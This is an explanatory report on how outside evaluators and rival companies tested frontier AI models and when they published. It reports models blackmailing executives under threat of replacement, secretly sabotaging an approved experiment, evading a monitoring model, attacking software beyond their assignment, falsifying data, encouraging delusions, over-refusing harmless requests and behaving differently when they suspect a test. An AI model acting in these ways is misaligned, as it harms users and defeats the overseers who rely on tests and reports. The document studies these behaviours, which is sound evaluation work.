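Apollo could draw a strong conclusion about Opus 4 from artificial scenarios because the checkpoint behaved badly in them. Good behaviour in similar scenarios is much weaker evidence once the model starts mentioning the test. Anthropic found few such remarks in its own audit of Opus 4, where an automated check flagged 5 of 414 transcripts. That audit and Apollo's tests aren't directly comparable, but by early 2026 the problem was serious enough to stop an assessment.

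The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and it did report findings. It asked the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of it doing so. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This seems to contradict Apollo, though the two groups used different tests. The institute's other results suggest that counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to measure how well it recognises a test. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, the model chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5, 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 50 per cent for guessing. Opus 4.6 was better at recognising a test but less likely to mention it.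 The institute warned that the model might behave differently when a chance to sabotage was real, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Anthropic and Apollo described the missing assessment a little differently. Anthropic opened its paragraph by writing that the work "did not yield conclusive results". Apollo wrote in *Scheming research*, its own list of assessments, that it had "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic's phrase could describe a completed experiment, while Apollo's makes clear that it chose to stop. But Anthropic published the full explanation and didn't include Apollo in the list of third-party assessments at the end of the card.

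### How long evaluators had

Anthropic has disclosed some access times for its recent models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its system card. The figures for the two earlier models come from miclchen, who quotes their system cards for every figure except Apollo's time with Sonnet 4.5, which comes from a paper by Stein and colleagues.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed access |
|---|---|---|
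| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | from September 22 |
| | Apollo Research | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing from November 13 |
| | US CAISI | one week, with at least 2 to 3 days of hands-on attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| | US CAISI | one week |
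| | Apollo Research | first checkpoint 12 days before release; testing time not disclosed |

The Future of Life Institute gives the same September 22 date for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the arrangement for that model as "fairly short notice". According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time with Opus 4.6 was shorter than the 12-day window. All of these windows are far shorter than the 20 business days deemed appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

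Testing can be useful even in a short window. In its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI tried the model on hundreds of hacking challenges and, with the model's help, found previously unknown weaknesses in real software. People can check the results of such tests. Apollo, however, was trying to find out how a model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, and first had to work out how to test for that.

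Anthropic was short of time too. It disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations "under time pressure", and that a misaligned model could in principle interfere with its own tests. Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down, and argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than the company could maintain its formal tests.

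Anthropic could have given Apollo more time by sharing a checkpoint earlier or releasing the model later. Apollo didn't specify how much more time would have been enough, so nobody outside the two organisations can tell. Apollo could also have continued testing on the public model after February 5, as it had with Opus 4, but its entry for Opus 4.6 records only that it declined.

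## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic and a much larger organization than Apollo, also tested Anthropic's models. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's models in June and early July, and both published their findings on August 27. Unlike a nonprofit evaluator, each company had staff who build such models and stood to gain customers if the other's models did badly.

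### The models and the access

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, so both reports cover the same six models.

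All six models were already on the market, so this wasn't pre-deployment access. The testers used the API, which businesses use to build a model into their own software. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept their training to refuse dangerous requests. Bowman and colleagues warned that many of the results wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

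The two companies tested under different conditions. OpenAI usually tested Claude with its reasoning turned on, and it published extracts from what Opus 4 wrote while reasoning. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model didn't work well with Anthropic's testing software. In its largest experiment, Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, so the two reports' results for Claude Opus 4 come from somewhat different set-ups.

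### What Anthropic found

For that experiment, Anthropic's automated auditor was a version of Opus 4 without the usual refusals. It invented unusual situations from 250 short instructions and played the user in long conversations with each model. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the transcripts. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

Anthropic cautioned that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. A journalist therefore can't use them to report how often GPT-4.1 flatters its users. The scores are only useful for comparing models, and only where the difference is clear.

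When the system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs, weapons and terrorist attacks. A simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 seemed about as cautious as o3.

Bowman and colleagues found that every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst conversations, a model suggested that the user seek help for apparently delusional beliefs, then began encouraging those beliefs a few turns later. This was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It happened with o3 too, and Anthropic published a summary of a conversation in which o3 accepted an increasingly implausible murder conspiracy.

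o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless or mostly harmless requests, but only in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's opening summary gives a simpler ranking than its evidence supports. The summary rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but in the detailed results Anthropic groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. The o3 model also lost its lead over the Claude 4 models in a second experiment, in which a different automated auditor investigated each model 50 times, looking for harmful answers.

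Anthropic also reported unflattering results about its own models. Opus 4 was modestly more likely than any other model to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, which Anthropic considers risky because the model may have misjudged the situation. The Claude models were also much more successful at secretly sabotaging a task while another model watched, though Anthropic attributed most of that difference to its software, which made it harder for OpenAI's models to use tools. Overall, Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3, including both Claude models.

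### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested the models for hallucination, in which a model states invented facts as true. It asked them for facts about real people and for short answers to hard factual questions, without letting them search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time. They rarely stated anything false, but they often weren't much use. On the questions about people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

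On the short factual questions, OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. As an invented example, suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Both are wrong half the time when they answer, but the second gives 35 more correct answers and 35 more false ones. A headline that Claude "hallucinates less" and one that o3 "knows more" could therefore both be true. Which model is safer depends on whether the user can check the answers.

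OpenAI's reasoning models did poorly on these tests. GPT-4o, an older type of model, did best on the questions about people, and o4-mini did worst on the short factual questions.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. It asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 forms. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark a polite redirection as a harmful answer. The grader made these mistakes more often with the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than the other four even after OpenAI allowed for grading errors.

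In a second jailbreak test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal answers, then tried to talk it into revealing them. Sonnet 4 with reasoning turned off did extremely well and beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI called the results "arguably surprising", since its own reasoning models did better than its non-reasoning models.

The Claude models were best at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it, slightly ahead of o3. In the easier of two secret-keeping tests, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores.

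To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks it had designed with Apollo. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did similarly poorly. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### How fair the tests were

Both companies said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons. Each had used internal tests with few changes, which could help or hurt the other's models.

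Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software that it had built for Claude. The models had to request tools in ordinary text instead of through OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, and Anthropic blamed these mistakes almost entirely on its own set-up. It thought they made its most complex tests harder to interpret but didn't substantially change the findings on misuse and sycophancy.

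OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra level of instruction that Claude doesn't have. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison, which lowered its own models' scores. With it included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the tutor test and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75.

A company's tests might also be harder on its own models, because developers write tests for faults they have already seen. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and it had created the prompts in its test of conflicting instructions to attack its own models. It noted that other models might have weaknesses these prompts didn't reach. Anthropic likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. A competitor's good score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because nobody has yet searched as hard for the competitor's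 weak points.

### Published after GPT-5

The reports came out about seven weeks after Anthropic finished testing, and the companies used part of that time to exchange results. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so its newest model had been public for 20 days when the reports came out. Neither report included an outside test of it.

Counting from each model's release, as in the table of METR's reports, gives a longer delay of 133 days for o3 and 97 days for Opus 4. The findings came too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the models at launch, but they still applied to customers who kept using them. Anthropic thought further major surprises were unlikely because people had already used the models for some time.

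OpenAI addressed the timing by mentioning GPT-5 throughout its report. It described the four tested models as those that powered ChatGPT "at the time", and said that GPT-5 had brought substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic noted in its summary that GPT-5 hadn't been available during testing. It also mentioned its own newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and reported "significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy". It acknowledged that its updates since the exercise had been smaller than OpenAI's.

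Readers therefore had a competitor's findings about the older models and each developer's own account of its newer ones. The companies could have run the same tests on GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but neither reported testing the other's new model.

Relations between the companies had also worsened. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The ban shows that a company testing a competitor's model needs the competitor's permission and can lose it over a dispute unrelated to safety, though there's no evidence that the ban prevented a retest.

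### Testing competitors without a joint agreement

Anthropic had already published findings about its competitors' models in June 2025, in the study of "agentic misalignment" that followed the publicity over Opus 4 and blackmail. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

In the design VentureBeat described, the best-known scenario was a version of the Opus 4 blackmail test, with an executive of the fictional company in place of the engineer. Anthropic also varied the reason a model might have to misbehave. In some versions the company threatened to replace the model, in others the company's plans conflicted with the goal Anthropic had given the model, and some had both. In a separate scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time.

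The table gives the published blackmail rates for seven of the models. The first five come from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and the last two come from Bowman and colleagues, who reported them again in the joint exercise.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
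| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (modified test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (modified test) |

Each of the main rates comes from 100 runs, so the difference between 80 and 79 per cent is a single run, too small to be meaningful. The results for o3 and o4-mini aren't directly comparable with the others, because Anthropic had to change the scenario to test them. DeepSeek-R1's rate, which Nolan called the lowest, was the lowest only among the five models the article listed. A chart caption in VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 per cent.

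Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and said it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. It called another scenario, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". The study also didn't include safeguards such as having a person or a second model check the agent's actions. In the case VentureBeat reported, blackmail dropped from 96 to 37 per cent when Anthropic told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to endanger people.

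Anthropic also had Claude judge whether the situation was real or a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it thought it was being tested. This makes all the rates above harder to interpret, because a competitor's model that is better at recognising tests could have a lower rate without being any safer.

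Neither Nolan nor VentureBeat printed a reply from any of the other developers. OpenAI came closest to replying two months later, when it wrote in the joint exercise that it tracks deception and self-preservation closely and works with outside partners on them. It didn't dispute Anthropic's numbers. Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek published no reports of their own alongside Anthropic's, so readers had only Anthropic's account of how those companies' models behaved.

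The study, however, covered far more of the industry than the joint exercise. Anthropic didn't need an agreement with every competitor, and it released its methods so that others could repeat the work.

### A sequel in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It appeared on Anthropic's research blog, but only two of its five authors are listed as Anthropic staff. One of the other three works at the UK AI Security Institute.

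In one of their scenarios, an agent at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Each of 12 models played the agent 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did, but many of them openly interfered without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

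The authors warned that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Their method for calculating error bars gives a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs a 95 per cent interval that goes up to about 16 per cent. For Gemini, with secret sabotage in 11 of 20, the interval is about 34 to 74 per cent. Gemini's rate is clearly higher than that of the ten models with none, but the data don't show how those ten compare with each other.

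They also disclosed that they developed the scenario by trying it repeatedly on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Opus 4.5. Adjusting a scenario to one model's weaknesses tends to make that model look worse. This can't be the whole explanation for Gemini's result, because Opus 4.5 never secretly sabotaged the experiment. But Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, and the researchers couldn't rule out a connection to the sabotage.

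### The conflict of interest

A company that tests a competitor can gain from a bad result, because customers may switch and regulators may look more closely at the competitor. The tester can produce such a result without inventing anything. It can choose scenarios its own model handles well, stop looking once it has found something damaging, or put the competitor's worst transcript at the top of its report.

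The 2025 reports offer some evidence against the crudest version of this worry, that each company only wanted to embarrass the other. Anthropic wrote that on most of its tests, o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's own best public models. OpenAI published results in which Claude came first, and it checked its grader's mistakes by hand even though the raw scores favoured OpenAI.

A company can benefit in less obvious ways, though. Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate in the June study, so Anthropic did not make itself look better than Google. But it could say, a month after unwelcome headlines about Claude, that the problem was not "a quirk of any particular company's approach". That may well be true, but it was also convenient for Anthropic. In the joint exercise, OpenAI concluded from Anthropic's tests that reasoning models are safer, which supported the strategy behind GPT-5. Two companies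 that publish on the same day also have a reason to soften their criticism of each other, because each knows what the other is about to release.

The case for letting competitors test each other's models is that they have useful tools, experience and access. Anthropic had a capable model without refusals to use as an auditor, and its staff had spent months looking for the same faults in Claude. It could also get OpenAI to relax its filters, which ordinary customers can't do. Some government institutes have comparable access, but few other outsiders do. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's work, in return, helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its own models.

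The companies used several safeguards, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

Open code and published transcripts help outsiders catch errors and false claims. Anthropic has released the materials for the blackmail scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues put all their transcripts online, so Google can check what Gemini did in each run. But open code doesn't show which scenarios the researchers tried and dropped, and outsiders can't fully repeat the joint exercise without the relaxed filters.

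Letting a company see the results before publication helps prevent technical mistakes, such as the trouble OpenAI's models had with tools. Anthropic said it exchanged results with OpenAI to avoid major misunderstandings, and didn't describe this as a right of approval. But a competitor could use the time to argue for gentler wording. Readers can't judge whether that happened here, because neither company published its earlier draft.

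A right of reply helps readers interpret the results. OpenAI could explain on the same day what it had learned from Anthropic's results and what it had changed since. But the reply is only useful to people who read both reports, and it can turn into advertising for a newer model that the other company hasn't tested.

In 2025, Anthropic also hid the models' names from the Claude model that scored them, though in rare cases a model identified itself. This stops the judge from scoring Claude higher because of its name, but it might still give higher scores to answers written in Claude's style. The 2026 study used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so the same concern applies to OpenAI's models instead.

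None of these safeguards settles who decides what counts as bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues noted that Google had not published rules for Gemini comparable to Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, so they judged Gemini by Claude's constitution. The choice of standard made little difference in this case, because few people would defend secret sabotage. It would matter more for whistleblowing or refusals, where developers can reasonably disagree. An independent body could choose the tests and the standard before anyone sees a result, which would address more of the objection than openness afterwards.

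### The proposed agreement of 2026

The two companies do not appear to have published a second joint exercise, but they have discussed one. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks on a new agreement. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year. Under the deal, each company would have API access to the models the other was already selling and would promise not to keep the other's data.

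News outlets disagreed about whether the cross-testing deal was still being negotiated. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* both described ongoing talks. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's article is for investors and relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so it is weak evidence that the talks ended. But the word "neared" in the original headline also suggests that the companies had not reached an agreement. A week earlier, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) had reported broader cooperation between OpenAI and its two main competitors.

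Ehsan gave several reasons why such a deal is difficult. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). The promise not to keep data seems designed to prevent this. Legal liability is harder to address. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, argued that a developer would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a competitor had warned about it. That liability would give customers some protection, since the developer couldn't easily ignore the warning, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody puts the warning in writing.

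The reported terms excluded unreleased models, so the public could have been using a model before the other company began to test it. The companies would therefore have avoided the most awkward kind of warning, one that arrives before release.

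## Reports that came after the release: Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra

Safety findings often reach the public after people have started using a model, even when no competitor is involved. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published no safety report for 22 days, leaving readers with no safety results in the meantime. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, September 3, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested Astra beforehand, published its own report 25 days later, but OpenAI's card had already summarized the institute's findings.

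### Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. PauseAI, a campaign group that later published a complaint against Google, called the model arguably the most capable that any company had released by then. Google published nothing about its safety tests at the time.

A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, according to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because Google considered this an "experimental" release.

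If Google had finished its tests before March 25, as the first statement implies, then either it hadn't written up the results or it had decided that an experimental model didn't need a report yet.

The first model card came out on April 16, together with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. TIME described the card as eight pages long, with only a brief section on safety tests, while Fortune counted six pages. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the safety information "meager" and found both the lateness and the lack of detail worrying.

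Google published a fuller document on April 28, which was 34 days after the first release. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, this was the first time Google mentioned "third party external testers", and it didn't name them. Google had promised a more detailed technical report once the finished model became fully available. More technical reports had appeared by June, but PauseAI found that none named the testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

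An experimental release arguably deserves different treatment, because the developer may still be changing the model and a report on one version could be wrong about the next. People who choose a model labeled experimental can also expect more faults.

But anyone could use the model from March 25, despite its "Experimental" label. The dangers a safety report covers, such as help with hacking or weapons, depend on what a model can do and who has access to it. Google's first card for the model covered the Preview version, which wasn't final either, so Google evidently could report on a model that might still change. PauseAI considers the Preview version essentially the same as the Experimental one. If that's right, Google could have published much the same six or eight pages three weeks earlier.

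### The parliamentarians' complaint

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on August 29, 2025, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in Seoul the year before. PauseAI published their open letter, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The signatories, from several parties, included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They wrote that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to commit to a specific timeline for future reports.

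Google rejected the charge. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson added that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. In April, Google had told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

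TIME also established that Google hadn't given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release. The spokesperson's statement could still be true, because the institute could have tested the model afterwards. But a reader who saw only Google's statement could easily assume that a government body had checked the model before its release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one looks at. Companies that signed the voluntary commitments agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open about how they do so, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, if they do. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report, which is presumably why the parliamentarians asked for a timeline. PauseAI accused Google of violating "the spirit" of the first commitment, a weaker charge than breaking it outright.

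The complaint about outside testing seems stronger to me than the one about the date.

By June, Google had published several documents about the model, but according to PauseAI, readers still couldn't learn from them who outside the company had tested it.

### Models without a report of their own

Like Google, OpenAI has been late with a report. Fortune pointed out that the company had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after launching the tool.

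In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said the model wouldn't get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Critics complained about the missing card, and later made the same complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 makes sense if the main purpose of a card is to warn about new abilities, but a less capable model can still behave badly. GPT-4.1 often helped with harmful requests in Anthropic's tests that summer, and the public learned of this more than four months after the model's release.

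One card can reasonably cover several closely related models, as long as the developer makes clear which results belong to which model. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

### The institute's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, 2026, starting with selected organisations. The company planned to extend access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and businesses that build on its models.

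AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. These filters sit outside the model and are meant to block hacking. In simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes attacked software outside its assignment, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

The public could read the first half of that sentence on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the institute's findings, which reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent). When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it appeared in 2 of 500. OpenAI also included the institute's main doubt about its own results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real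 targets.

The comparison in the second half of the sentence came on September 28. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security doesn't explain why Astra's figure is higher than the 12 per cent in the card. The institute may have used other tasks or counted the runs differently, so the higher figure isn't necessarily a correction.

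The comparison mattered because OpenAI's own comparison had the opposite result. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the announcement for leaving out the independent findings. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that Astra no longer had this problem. The institute's section in the card showed that it did, but not that an outside tester would find it worse than Sol.

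Both comparisons can be right because the tests were different, and OpenAI had other evidence to support its own. When it reran about 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for Sol. However, Apollo had only three days and cautioned that the low rates it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The institute's result is therefore an exception among the published comparisons, but an important one because it concerns the problem that OpenAI had advertised as fixed.

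The closest thing to a stated reason for the 25 days is OpenAI's statement in the card that the institute was running follow-up experiments on how much Astra's suspicion of being in a simulation affected its behaviour. That would explain a later report, but the experiments don't seem to have settled the question. On September 28 the institute still named this suspicion as the main limitation of its results, according to Help Net Security.

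There's no sign that OpenAI held up the comparison, or that AISI had it ready on September 3. Another outside tester, the security company Irregular, published faster. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was online by September 6 and compared Astra with Sol. But Irregular was measuring whether a model could break into real software and hardware, while AISI faced the problem of test awareness that had stopped Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

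On December 1, the institute published a second report involving Astra, testing it and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks by then, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards.

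| Publication | Publisher | Date | Days after first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Fuller document on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | April 28, 2025 | 34 |
| System card for GPT-6 Astra, with AISI's first findings | OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | 0 |
| Comparison of Astra with earlier models | AISI | September 28, 2026 | 25 |
| Network test of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | December 1, 2026 | 89 (Astra) |

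### The earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the institute had published a report on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. The report came out while most people still couldn't use the model, which is unusual for an outside finding.

AISI reported continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It was testing what Mythos Preview could do when told to attack, a narrower question than the one it studied with Astra in September, which was what the model would do without permission. A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation matters less in a test of ability, because breaking into a test network demonstrates the skill even if the model thinks the network is fake.

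Even so, the April report couldn't show how exceptional Mythos Preview was without a second model for comparison. The institute tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With scores this close, Mythos Preview no longer looked exceptional.

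The December report also refers back to April. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute on "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" and describes the two Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview. But the December test used a much harder network than the small, weakly defended one used in April. The article mentions no attempt by Mythos Preview on the harder network. The direct comparison is with Sol, which tried that network and failed.

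### Tests that can start only after release

Some evaluators never ask the developer for access. METR tested models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, this way. Such tests can begin only once the model files are public, so a delay of some weeks is unavoidable and nobody is at fault.

Government institutes do similar work. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. In another study, AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

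When someone tests a downloadable model, other people can repeat the test on exactly the same model. But a warning comes too late, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A company that sells access to a model can still add a safeguard or withdraw it.

Even a tester with early access may need the finished product. In 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer. It used that access to learn how the system worked, then looked for security holes in the released version. The holes it found were partly in the product around the model, so a test of the model alone could have missed them.

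### Why reports come late

Unfinished testing most likely explains the institute's September report on Astra. Testing can take a long time. In the December test, a typical successful run by Astra lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security.

An evaluator can publish what it knows before it has finished investigating. In July 2026, AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own tests. AISI published an account about a week later, while it was still investigating, and promised to share more. A further analysis followed on October 23. For Astra, the summary in OpenAI's card served the same purpose as AISI's first account, but OpenAI published it.

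Confidentiality review is a weaker explanation for Astra because there was little left to keep secret. By September 8, the central finding was public in the card, and Gooding had quoted Robert Kirk, a researcher at the institute, on it. The other two models in the comparison had been on sale for months. Review could still have taken some of the 25 days, since the institute had tested a pre-release version.

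Delaying a report about a security hole can protect users, but only until the hole is fixed. CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. On September 12, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) publicly described the two holes CAISI had found. An earlier announcement could have helped attackers if OpenAI hadn't yet fixed them.

Staged release makes it possible to argue that a late report was on time. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on the same day as the Preview version, but 22 days after the Experimental version. It is fairer to count from the day the public could first use the model, which was March 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same rule favours Anthropic in the case of Mythos Preview, since the public had no access to the model when the institute's report came out.

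Competition is harder to demonstrate as a cause of late reports, because no company gives it as a reason. A developer that fears losing customers to a competitor has a motive to release a model as soon as it works and write the report afterwards. What happened at Google fits this explanation, but it also fits a company that thought an experimental model needed no model card. The best evidence that competition affects safety work still comes from anonymous sources who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter tests, and they were describing the time allowed for testing, not the date of publication.

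All these pressures matter more when nobody has to publish by a set date. Google could take three weeks to publish its first card because the Seoul commitments contained no deadline, and METR's reports from 2024 and early 2025 sometimes came months after the models. Newer legal deadlines apply much more to developers than to outside testers.

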